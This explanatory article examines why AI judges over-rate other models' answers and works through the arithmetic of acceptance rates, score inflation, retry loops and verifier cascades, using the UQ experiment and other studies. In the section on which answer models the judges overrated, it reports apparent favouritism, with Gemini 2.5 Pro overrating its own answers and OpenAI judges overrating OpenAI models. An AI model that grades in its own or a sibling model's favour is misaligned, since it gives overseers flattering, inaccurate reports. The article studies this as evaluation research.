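# Over-optimism in model-graded evaluation: predicted versus actual accuracy when an AI judges other AI systems' answers

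## What does it mean for an AI judge to be over-optimistic?

In model-graded evaluation, an AI judge, usually a large language model (LLM), is over-optimistic if it tends to mark more of other models' answers correct than actually are. Suppose a judge reads 100 answers to very hard exam questions and marks 80 of them correct, but only 13 match the answer key, which the judge never saw. Someone who saw only the judge's grades would put the score at 80%, which is 67 percentage points too high.

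These figures are rounded from a real experiment in *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study of unsolved questions. In the experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded 500 answers to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions with known answers. The term "over-optimism" comes from the same paper.

The grading model is the judge, and the model whose answers it grades is the answer model. (Papers also call the judge a validator, verifier or grader, and the answer model a generator, solver or candidate.) The share of answers that the judge marks correct is the predicted accuracy, since it serves as a forecast of what a trustworthy marking would find. The share that is correct according to an answer key, a program or expert graders is the actual accuracy. The over-optimism gap is then

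gap = predicted accuracy − actual accuracy

in percentage points. In the example it is 80 − 13 = +67. A judge that marks too many correct answers wrong has a negative gap. The same subtraction appears in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) under the name "accuracy inflation".

### Why models grade other models

A program can grade some answers without an AI judge. It can compare the letter picked in a multiple-choice test with the right letter, and it can usually tell whether two mathematical expressions are equal. Free-form answers are harder to grade. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that so many paraphrases can make the same point that nobody can list all the acceptable ones in advance. Essays are an extreme case. Two adequate solutions to a legal case can share little wording while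 making equivalent arguments, so *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built from German public-law exams, uses the median score from three AI judges.

Human experts can grade such answers, but they are slow and expensive. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) recruited financial professionals to write 160 questions with model solutions, and each question and solution took about an hour to create, clean and verify. Grading then required three annotations for each of 1,200 responses. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, graders spent more than a minute on each response even though they had the right answer and mostly needed to compare. An AI judge does this work cheaply and at any scale. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), it has become common practice to publish the fraction of responses that the judge marks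 correct as the result, which means the predicted accuracy is used in place of the actual accuracy.

Some questions have no known answer. Nie and colleagues' main collection consists of 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Answers to 144 of them passed the default judging procedure, a chain of three checks, and the team could find experts to check only 91 of those. The gap between predicted and actual accuracy still exists on such questions, but nobody can compute it. At best, experts label a small part of the answers, called a calibration sample, and use it to estimate how often the judge errs. Most measurements of the gap therefore come from questions with known answers, which researchers withhold from the judge and use afterwards to check its verdicts.

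### Judging with and without a key

An AI judge's task depends on whether it is given a known correct answer. In reference-free judging, the model sees only the question and the answer it must judge. One such prompt, from *VerifyBench* (2025), gives the judge a maths problem and a proposed solution and asks it to "try to tell whether the given completion is a correct answer". In reference-based judging, the prompt also includes a correct answer. The version in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tells the judge to accept a response only if its final answer is "semantically equivalent" to the reference, and to use no outside knowledge. Reference-based judging is therefore mostly comparison, while reference-free judging requires the model to work out, or already know, whether the answer is true. For facts, *SAGE* (2025) points out, the reference-free judge can rely only on what it learned in training.

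AI judges are much more reliable when they have the answer key. Chandak and colleagues compared judging with and without the key on competition mathematics, where a program could supply the true grades. They measured agreement with Scott's π, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the key and 0.98 with it. A model about 400 times smaller, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 0.97 with the key. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged answers in ordinary language without a key, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted, which pushes scores upwards.

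*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) makes a similar comparison on 500 test pairs. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's success rates on correct and wrong answers, so coin-flipping scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 with neither a reference answer nor background knowledge in the prompt, and 0.919 with the reference. The paper notes that part of this advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

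Giving a judge a reference answer can cause other errors. Judges that have only the reference to go by mark down correct answers that it leaves out, according to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. The judges often ignored it and graded by what they had learned in training, even though the task was to follow the reference. For some tasks, it is also easier to check an answer directly than to compare it with a reference. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a judge can look for the loop, whereas comparing the drawing with another correct network is a hard computational problem. Still, over-optimism is mainly a problem in reference-free judging, where nothing in the prompt contradicts a plausible wrong answer.

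### The four possible outcomes

Each answer is either correct or wrong, and the judge either accepts or rejects it. For the opening example, the rates that Nie and colleagues published are enough to work out the counts:

| | Correct by the key | Wrong by the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 60 | 344 | 404 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 91 | 96 |
| Total | 65 | 435 | 500 |

The predicted accuracy is 404 out of 500, or 80.8%, and the actual accuracy is 65 out of 500, or 13%. Three further rates describe the judge:

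- The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 60 of 65, or 92.3%. Papers also call it sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 344 of 435, or 79.1%. It is also known as the false positive rate, and it equals one minus the specificity.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are in fact correct, here 60 of 404, or 14.9%.

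This judge accepted all but five of the good answers and nearly all the bad ones. The true acceptance rate is based only on the good answers, so on its own it makes the judge look better than it is. In the limiting case that Lee and colleagues describe, a judge accepts every answer. Its true acceptance rate is then 100%, and so is the predicted accuracy, whatever the quality of the answers.

These rates depend on two properties of the judge. The first is its acceptance threshold, which is how convincing an answer must be for the judge to mark it correct. A lenient judge has a low threshold, and lowering it further raises both acceptance rates. The second is discrimination, which is how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of its threshold. A simple measure of discrimination is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. The judge in the table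 scores about 13 points on this measure, compared with 100 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts answers at random.

Unlike the two acceptance rates, precision depends heavily on the share of answers that are correct, as well as on the judge. If 435 of the 500 answers had been correct and 65 wrong, the same judge with the same acceptance rates would have had a precision of about 89% instead of 15%. The gap also depends on this share, so a gap measured on hard questions does not apply to easy ones.

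### Counting verdicts or averaging probabilities

There are two ways to get a predicted accuracy from a judge. The usual one is to ask whether each answer is correct and take the share marked correct. The other is to ask for the probability that each answer is correct and average the probabilities. The two results can differ widely. If a judge gives each of ten answers a 60% chance of being correct, and marks as correct any answer that is more likely right than wrong, the first method gives a predicted accuracy of 100% and the second gives 60%.

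Using the average of a judge's probabilities to predict accuracy is justified in theory if those probabilities are calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard definition: among predictions made with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. The average of a calibrated judge's probabilities would therefore match the actual accuracy up to sampling noise, even if the judge could not tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge that assigned a probability of 13% to every answer in the opening example would have no discrimination but a gap of zero.

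In practice, judges seldom come close to this. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined models on a related task, judging whether a document is relevant to a search query. Every model had over 95% confidence in its yes-or-no verdicts, whether they were right or wrong. If the judge in the opening case were similarly confident, giving a probability of 95% to each of the 80 answers it accepts and 5% to each of the 20 it rejects, the average would be 77%. Averaging would then remove only three points of the 67-point gap.

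Researchers do use the averaging method. To find difficult questions, Nie and colleagues had one model attempt each candidate question and another make three estimates of the probability that the attempt was correct. They kept a question only if the estimates averaged 40% or lower. Nobody could check the estimates, since the questions had no known answers. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, collected a verdict and a probability for each of more than 400,000 judgments but based their main analysis on the verdicts. Most of the evidence on over-optimism also comes from counting verdicts.

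### Preference, overconfidence and disagreement

Much of the research on AI judges concerns preference, where the judge picks the better of two answers and the result is a win rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, separates this from accuracy evaluation, where the judge grades each response by itself to estimate the share that is correct. A win rate doesn't measure that share. One answer can win even when both are wrong, so a model could beat its rival 60% of the time with an actual accuracy of zero. Judges can also be better at picking than at grading. Krumdick and colleagues found that their judges agreed with experts more often on pairs built to contain exactly one correct answer than on single answers. They had expected this, because a large difference in quality makes the choice fairly easy.

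Over-optimism also differs from overconfidence, which occurs when a model's stated confidence in its own answers exceeds its success rate. ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 leading models for overconfidence on 200 unpublished questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. On a set of exam questions with images, Choi and colleagues found all eight of their models overconfident on average, by 59.6 points in the worst case. Like an over-optimism gap, that figure is a forecast minus an outcome, but it involves only one model, which rates each answer as it produces it. The two concepts are closest when a model judges its own finished answers or those of a sibling model, meaning one from the same developer or model family.

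Judges can also be overconfident in their verdicts, which *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) treats as a known fault and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured for 14 models. Overconfidence does not necessarily inflate a score. A judge that is 95% sure of every verdict but right about 80% of them is overconfident. If half of its errors are wrong acceptances and half are wrong rejections, though, they cancel and the gap between predicted and actual accuracy is zero.

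Agreement with human raters is a poor guide to the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, because every error lowers agreement, while wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in the gap. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, an AI judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, so it predicted an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with the 72.0% the humans found, a gap of about −10 points. A judge that agreed with the raters on only 70% of answers would have had no gap if its errors had been evenly split between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

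Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how often their errors are lenient. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GLM-5.3 was right on 96.7% of items and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 96.5%. The paper's leniency figures are consistent with 51 of GLM-5.3's 59 errors being lenient, compared with 34 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 63.

A judge can have high agreement with the correct verdicts while barely evaluating the answers. Choi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, and 84% of its verdicts were right. GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right equally often. That judge would have put GPT-5.5's accuracy at 100%, nearly 20 points too high.

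Low agreement between an AI judge and human raters may arise because the raters disagree with each other. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that one human examiner scored 1.0 and another scored 7.0. The first gave a low score because the answer never cited the decisive section of the law, and the second gave a higher one because the reasoning implied it. Three AI judges scored the same answer between 5.5 and 6.0. Whether they were too generous depends on which examiner's score is used as the standard.

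## How do a judge's errors turn into an inflated score?

A judge's predicted accuracy depends on how readily it accepts correct and wrong answers, and on how many of each it receives. Let *a* be the answer model's actual accuracy, *T* the judge's true acceptance rate and *F* its false acceptance rate. A share *a* of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts a fraction *T* of those. The other 1 − *a* are wrong, and the judge accepts a fraction *F* of them. Adding the two groups gives

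predicted accuracy = a × T + (1 − a) × F

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's grading of the 500 exam answers, the calculation is 0.13 × 0.923 + 0.87 × 0.791 = 0.808, which matches the 80.8% found by counting. Wrong answers contribute about 69 of those 81 percentage points.

The formula is older than language models. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the "classical misclassification relationship". If *T* and *F* are known, solving the formula for *a* recovers the actual accuracy, a step that Lee and colleagues trace to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

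Subtracting *a* from the predicted accuracy gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a) × F − a × (1 − T)

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. The two are equal, and the gap is zero, when

a = F / (F + 1 − T)

An imperfect judge is over-optimistic about answer models below this accuracy and too strict with those above it.

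### One judge and four answer models

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3. Lee and colleagues use these error rates in their own example. The table shows this judge's results per 100 answers for answer models of different strength.

| Actual accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Predicted accuracy | Gap (points) |
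|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 26.1 | 1.3 | 37.8% | +24.8 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 5.0 | 60.0% | +10.0 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75.0% | 0 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 9.5 | 87.0% | −8.0 |

The judge has the same error rates in every row. It nearly triples the weakest model's score because that model gives 87 wrong answers, each with a 30% chance of being accepted, and only 13 correct answers that the judge could wrongly reject. The strongest model gives mostly correct answers, so the proportions are reversed. The gap can range from +30 points for a model that is always wrong to −10 points for one that is always right.

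The answer model's accuracy at which the gap is zero depends on the ratio of the judge's two error rates, not their size. A far better judge that accepts 99% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones also has no gap at 75% accuracy, but it overrates the 13% model by only 2.5 points. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rates on the exam questions, the gap is zero at about 91% accuracy. If those rates stayed the same, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would overrate every answer model less accurate than that.

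### Differences between models shrink

A judge that overrates weak models and underrates strong ones also makes them look more alike. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that when the same judge grades two models, the difference between their predicted accuracies equals the difference between their actual accuracies multiplied by *T* − *F*. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J, and it is the simple measure of discrimination introduced earlier. For the judge in the table it is 0.6, so models with actual accuracies of 50% and 60% get predicted accuracies of 60% and 66%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the exam questions it is 0.13, so a 20-point lead would shrink to less than three points.

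The shrinkage also makes it harder to tell a real difference from luck. Detecting the difference between the 50% and 60% models with the same confidence would take about 2.6 times as many questions with the judge in the table as with a perfect judge. Given enough questions, the better model should still score higher. Some people take this as a reason not to worry about inflated scores, since the ranking stays the same if every model's score is distorted in the same way.

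This defence requires *T* and *F* to be the same for both models, and they often aren't. Fiedler had two judges grade the reasoning of Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The judges saw the reasoning but not the model's final choice of letter. In biology, Gemma 3 got 76.6% of the questions right and Qwen 2.5 got 71.8%. One judge, Mistral Large, predicted 69.9% for Gemma 3 and 82.6% for Qwen 2.5, so Gemma 3's lead of about five points became a deficit of nearly thirteen. The main cause was a difference in true acceptance rates. Mistral Large accepted about 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only about 75% of Gemma 3's, while its false acceptance rates for the two were fairly close, at 60% and 65%. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also rated Qwen 2.5 higher, even though it belongs to the same family as Gemma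 3.

The law questions in the same study show the opposite combination. Mistral Large predicted accuracies of 72.3% for Gemma 3 and 69.8% for Qwen 2.5. The actual figures were 33.4% and 30.8%, so both predictions were about 39 points too high, but the difference between them was almost right. Fiedler attributes this to luck. With a *T* − *F* of only 0.14 to 0.18, the judge should have reduced the real difference of 2.6 points to less than half a point, but it also accepted a slightly larger share of Gemma 3's wrong answers, which happened to offset the reduction.

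### A zero gap can hide many errors

At an actual accuracy of 75%, the judge in the table gets the score exactly right even though 15% of its verdicts are wrong. In a similar real case from Fiedler's data, Gemma 4 31B predicted an accuracy of 74.9% for Qwen 2.5 in mathematics, and the actual accuracy was 73.5%. Using a separate third of the questions, Fiedler estimated that the judge misgraded 8% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. These rates imply that about one verdict in eight was wrong and that the two kinds of error were almost equally common.

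Such a judge is good enough if only the overall score matters. Anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for example to decide which answers to publish or train on, still gets all the errors. The match also holds at only one level of accuracy. The judge from the table would show no bias on a model that is right 75% of the time, but on a model that is right 30% of the time, the predicted accuracy would be 48%. A small gap in a trial run is therefore weak evidence about a new answer model or a harder set of questions, unless the trial also measured *T* and *F* separately.

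### Accuracy and agreement as warning signs

High agreement with the correct labels limits the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, but only on the answers where agreement was measured. Each wrong verdict changes the count of accepted answers by one, so the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong verdicts. If a judge grades 90% of a set of answers correctly, its score for that set is off by at most 10 points. The gap reaches 10 points when all the errors go in the same direction, and that is more than the difference between many competing models.

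The limit no longer applies when the judge grades other answers. For example, a judge might accept 98% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time, 92% of the judge's verdicts are correct, and the gap between predicted and actual accuracy is about 4 points. If a model is right only 13% of the time, the same judge's predicted accuracy is 65%, a gap of 52 points. The judge's tendency to accept wrong answers has little effect on the first result because so few of those answers are wrong.

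*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 judge models with human markers on nine answer models' replies to 400 trivia questions. The judges were given the reference answers. The paper reports that judges with over 90% agreement could still be more than 10 points off in the score. On any single set of yes-or-no verdicts, agreement that high would keep the error under 10 points, so the two figures presumably cover somewhat different sets. A more useful finding is that the direction of the error could change with the answer model. One small judge, Gemma 2B, scored some models higher than the humans did and others much lower, as would a judge whose errors cancel out for models of mid-range accuracy.

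Agreement can also look impressive because some of it would occur by chance. If half the correct labels are "yes", someone who tosses a coin will match 50% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on the same scale as the Scott's π mentioned earlier:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. The judges picked the better of two responses, so the results don't measure an over-optimism gap. Raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark, by an average of about 10 points on RewardBench, 24 on JudgeBench and 39 on MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, the difference for individual judges ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points.

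The paper emphasizes the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, where the best judge had 84.9% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement probably explains only a small part of that gap. Human raters could choose either response or call a tie, and the paper puts chance agreement at about a third. At that level, 84.9% raw agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.77. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the ties, which the study leaves out when it calculates raw agreement but apparently keeps when it calculates kappa. RewardBench has no ties, so it gives a cleaner comparison. There, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 95.6% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.90, while the much smaller Qwen 3 8B had a respectable 82.9% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.62.

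Correcting for chance does not reveal the gap, however. Kappa still does not distinguish between the two kinds of error, and it changes with the share of correct answers even if the judge does not. For the judge with *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3, kappa is 0.33 on the 13% model, 0.60 on the 75% model and 0.34 on the 95% model. Kappa is almost the same on the 13% and 95% models, though their gaps are +25 and −8 points. Raw agreement does not reveal the gap either, since it is highest, at 89%, on the 95% model, while the gap is zero on the 75% model.

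Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, because it does not depend on what share of the answers is correct. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as *T* − *F*. In one of their examples, two judges check 1,000 responses, 83 of which are safety violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless responses. Judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. Judge B has the higher ordinary accuracy, 90% against 85%, but Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A, whose *T* − *F* is higher, at 0.61 against 0.49.

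The paper prefers the judge with the highest balanced accuracy because a higher *T* − *F* preserves more of the difference between two models. In 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, this method picked the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy. But the preferred judge's reported rate can be further from the actual rate. The counts in the example imply that Judge A would report a violation rate of 19.6% and Judge B 11.6%, when the actual rate is 8.3%. Judge A is better for comparing models or for a score that someone will correct afterwards, but anyone publishing the raw rate would get a closer figure from Judge B.

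### When the judge chooses the answers

Judges also help produce answers. In a common method, a model retries a question until a judge accepts its answer, then submits that answer. The judge would score the submitted answers as 100% accurate, but the actual accuracy on a question approaches the judge's precision, because the judge accepted every submitted answer.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out that more computing power cannot raise this ceiling. They judged programs with unit tests, which run code on sample inputs, and used a second, much more thorough set of tests to find the true result. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of the programs that passed the first tests were wrong. When they assumed that a wrong program does harm, the best number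 of attempts was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing. The problems still unsolved after several attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be a mistake.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how quickly the ceiling is reached. If a question gets at most *N* attempts, the chance of handing in a correct answer is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

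where *s* is the chance that the judge accepts any one attempt. Take the judge with *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3 and a model that has a 13% chance of being right on each attempt. Then *s* is 0.378 and the precision is 0.117 / 0.378, or 31%. The chance of handing in a correct answer is 12% with one attempt, 28% with five and just under 31% with ten. Retrying has more than doubled the actual accuracy, but the gap has grown from 25 points to 69.

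In practice the result can be worse, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. In one pass, the same judge has a precision of 75%, since it accepts most of the correct answers and rejects most of the wrong ones. If the model must retry until the judge accepts, every question ends with an accepted answer, including those the model can't solve. Predicted accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, while actual accuracy stays at 50%. Real models are less extreme but tend toward the same pattern. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% on 128 competition problems and almost never solved 44 of them. Precision measured over a whole test can therefore overstate the accuracy that retrying will achieve.

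A stronger answer model usually raises precision, even though its mistakes may be harder to catch. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from an old model, Vicuna-7B, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Both can be true because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

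### Repeated checks with correlated errors

One remedy is to check each answer several times and accept it only if every check approves. This works less well than it would if the errors were independent, because an answer that misleads a judge once is likely to mislead it again, and may mislead similar judges too. With *F* = 0.3, five independent checks would let through only 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24%, of wrong answers.

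Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how much this matters. In the main example, half of the answers are correct, and the checks accept every correct answer and an average of 30% of wrong ones. Some wrong answers are more convincing than others, so two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The table gives the precision, which is the share of answers passing all the checks that are correct.

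| Checks | If errors were independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, 20 times the share expected if the checks were independent. The first checks remove the wrong answers that are easy to spot, so the wrong answers that reach later checks are increasingly ones that almost always pass. If a tenth of the wrong answers pass every check, precision cannot exceed 91%, however many checks there are.

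Extra checks can also do harm when the judge sometimes rejects correct answers. Han's second example keeps the same false acceptance rates but lets the true acceptance rate vary between answers, with an average of 67%. Precision rises from 69% with one check to a peak of 79% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty. But by Han's formulas, only about 18% of correct answers pass all five checks, so a model that is right half the time would have a predicted accuracy of about 12%, which is 38 points too low. These figures come from calculations and simulations, and Han had not yet measured the correlation for a real judge.

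Iyengar measured a milder rule, in which the majority of several verdicts decides, using answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and verdicts from eight AI judges. Each check goes to one of the eight at random. Majority voting amplifies whatever most judges believe. If 60% of judges would accept a wrong answer, a vote of nine accepts it 73% of the time, but if only 40% would, the vote accepts it 27% of the time. Voting therefore helps if most wrong answers fool a minority of judges. More exactly, it raises precision on a question only if it increases the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones.

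On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, taking a vote of nine verdicts instead of using one did not help. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Voting raised the true acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the false acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4%. Predicted accuracy rose because both rates did, while average precision per question stayed at about 72%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting cut the false acceptance rate by a quarter and raised the true acceptance rate by 7%. Average precision rose from 57% to 64%, and with 64 attempts per question, the share of submitted answers that were correct rose by 4.8 points.

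## How large was the gap when judges graded very hard questions?

In the UQ experiment, three AI judges with a plain prompt put the accuracy of a pool of exam answers at 49%, 88% and 89%, but the actual accuracy was 13%. The opening example comes from the same experiment but used a more demanding prompt.

### An exam in place of unsolved questions

The UQ project needed judges that could screen AI answers to unsolved questions before experts reviewed them, but unsolved questions have no answer key for testing the judges. Nie and colleagues considered having experts check every verdict, but thought this would be costly and hard to scale. They instead tested the judges on Humanity's Last Exam, which has known answers and questions similar to theirs in difficulty and variety.

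They removed the multiple-choice questions from the exam's 2,158 text-only questions, since their own collection has none, and drew 500 of the rest at random. Five models from the first half of 2025 answered them, producing 2,500 answers: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same five models then acted as judges, seeing the question and the answer but not the answer key.

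This substitution only works if judges behave similarly on both kinds of question. To check, the team ran the same judges on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had known answers and had passed the same filters as the unsolved ones. Their accuracy followed much the same pattern as on the exam. But with only 30 questions, a judge that was right on 65% of the answers would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

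Results may also differ because exam questions have short, definite answers, while many of the unsolved mathematics questions ask for a proof. The exam's makers also rejected questions that leading models could answer, which favours questions where the answer a model is most likely to give is wrong. A judge likely to give the same answer will tend to accept it, so the exam may be an unusually hard test for judges.

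### How many answers each judge accepted

To save money, the team measured most judging methods on only 500 of the answers, 100 from each model, with no question repeated. The resulting table gives the share of correct verdicts, the precision and the true acceptance rate. It omits the predicted accuracy, but readers can calculate it from those three rates.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given the plain prompt, which asks it to "judge whether the given answer is correct for the question". Its verdicts were right 21.60% of the time, its precision was 13.26% and its true acceptance rate was 90.77%. Let *C* be the unknown number of correct answers among the 500.

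1. Claude accepted 0.9077 × *C* correct answers.
2. These were 13.26% of everything it accepted, so it accepted 0.9077 × *C* / 0.1326, or about 6.85 × *C*, answers in all.
3. It therefore accepted about 5.94 × *C* wrong answers. It also rejected 0.09 × *C* correct ones, which brings its errors to about 6.03 × *C*.
4. Since 78.4% of its 500 verdicts were wrong, it made 392 errors, and *C* = 392 / 6.03 = 65.

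Of the 500 answers, 65 (13%) were correct. Claude accepted 59 of those and 386 of the 435 wrong answers. It therefore accepted 445 answers in total, which gives a predicted accuracy of 89%.

The table shows the results of this calculation for the three judges with published rates for a single prompt. The opening example uses the detailed prompt.

| Judge | Prompt | Answers accepted | Predicted accuracy | Gap (points) | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate |
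|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plain | 445 | 89% | +76 | 91% | 89% |
| o3-mini | Plain | 441 | 88% | +75 | 97% | 87% |
| o3 | Plain | 246 | 49% | +36 | 78% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Detailed | 404 | 81% | +68 | 92% | 79% |
| o3-mini | Detailed | 420 | 84% | +71 | 98% | 82% |
| o3 | Detailed | about 147 | about 29% | about +16 | 50% | about 26% |

The published rates for Claude and o3-mini correspond to whole numbers of answers, which is a good sign that the counts are right. The rates for o3 with the plain prompt fit a total of 499 answers instead of 500, perhaps because one verdict was missing. Its rates with the detailed prompt match whole numbers only approximately.

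With the plain prompt, Claude's verdicts contained almost no information about which answers were correct. It accepted 445 answers, of which 59 were correct, while a random selection of that size would contain about 58. Its true and false acceptance rates differed by only two percentage points, well within the range of chance. The judge o3 did better, with 51 correct answers among the 246 it accepted, compared with about 32 in a random selection of that size. According to the paper, over-optimism was smaller for o3 than for o3-mini but still present.

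Even so, nearly four in five of the answers that o3 accepted were wrong. That is a problem for the UQ project, which is meant to spare experts from reading bad answers. For half of the accepted answers to be correct, o3 would have had to accept less than 12% of the wrong answers, instead of 45%, while still accepting the same share of correct ones.

Under the detailed prompt, the judge must work out at least a partial solution of its own and compare the answer with it. The judge must also reject any answer that is partial, lacks detail or contains an error. Claude and o3-mini still accepted more than 80% of the answers. The prompt affected o3 more, reducing its gap from 36 points to about 16.

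With the better prompt, the share of o3's verdicts that were right rose from 58% to 71%, which Nie and colleagues count as a sizeable improvement. The main change was that o3 became stricter. It rejected half of the correct answers, up from about a fifth, and the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers fell from 34 points to about 24. That fall could be due to chance, since there were only 65 correct answers, but there is no sign that the prompt helped o3 tell right answers from wrong ones.

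The exam was so hard that a judge could have been right 87% of the time by rejecting every answer. No judging method in the paper was that accurate. The best multi-step method reached 85.4%.

The true acceptance rates are uncertain because there were few correct answers, and the 78% for o3 has a margin of error of about 10 points. The predicted accuracies are more reliable, with margins of less than five points, because they use all 500 verdicts. The actual accuracy depends on the exam's answer key, which contains some errors that *HLE-Verified* (2026) set out to find and correct. However, hundreds of entries would have to be wrong to close a gap as large as Claude's.

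### Which answer models the judges overrated

Nie and colleagues also calculated the gap for each pair of judge and answer model. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers far more than the other models' answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated all five models. OpenAI's judges overrated answers from other OpenAI models. A multi-step judge built on o3 removed most of this pattern.

Claude's row of large gaps fits the counts above, since it accepts nearly nine answers in ten and so can't favour some models much over others. Even a judge that treats all models alike overrates weak ones more, so the other two patterns could arise without favouritism, though they look like it. With o3's acceptance rates for the plain prompt, a model that is right 5% of the time would have a gap of about 42 points, and one that is right 20% of the time would have a gap of about 32.

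This effect could explain part of the OpenAI pattern if the smaller models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were among the weaker answerers, but it can't explain why Gemini overrated itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so an unbiased judge should have overrated it less than either.

### Unstable rankings

The team also tested whether inflated scores still put models in the right order. Six judges, ranging in strength from a single o3-mini to the multi-step judge built on o3, ranked the five answer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one judge, and a model could drop several places under another. Stronger judges did not steadily get closer to the ranking based on the answer key, though the strongest judge matched it.

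Weak discrimination can by itself cause much of this instability. Claude's *T* − *F* with the plain prompt is only 0.02, so a real lead of 10 points would shrink to 0.2 points in the judge's scores, or one answer in 500. Chance typically moves the difference between two such scores by about two points.

With o3 as the judge, the same lead would appear as 3.4 points, and chance would typically shift it by about three points. If the verdicts on the two models were independent, the weaker model would come out ahead about one time in seven. Any favouritism by the judge would add further errors.

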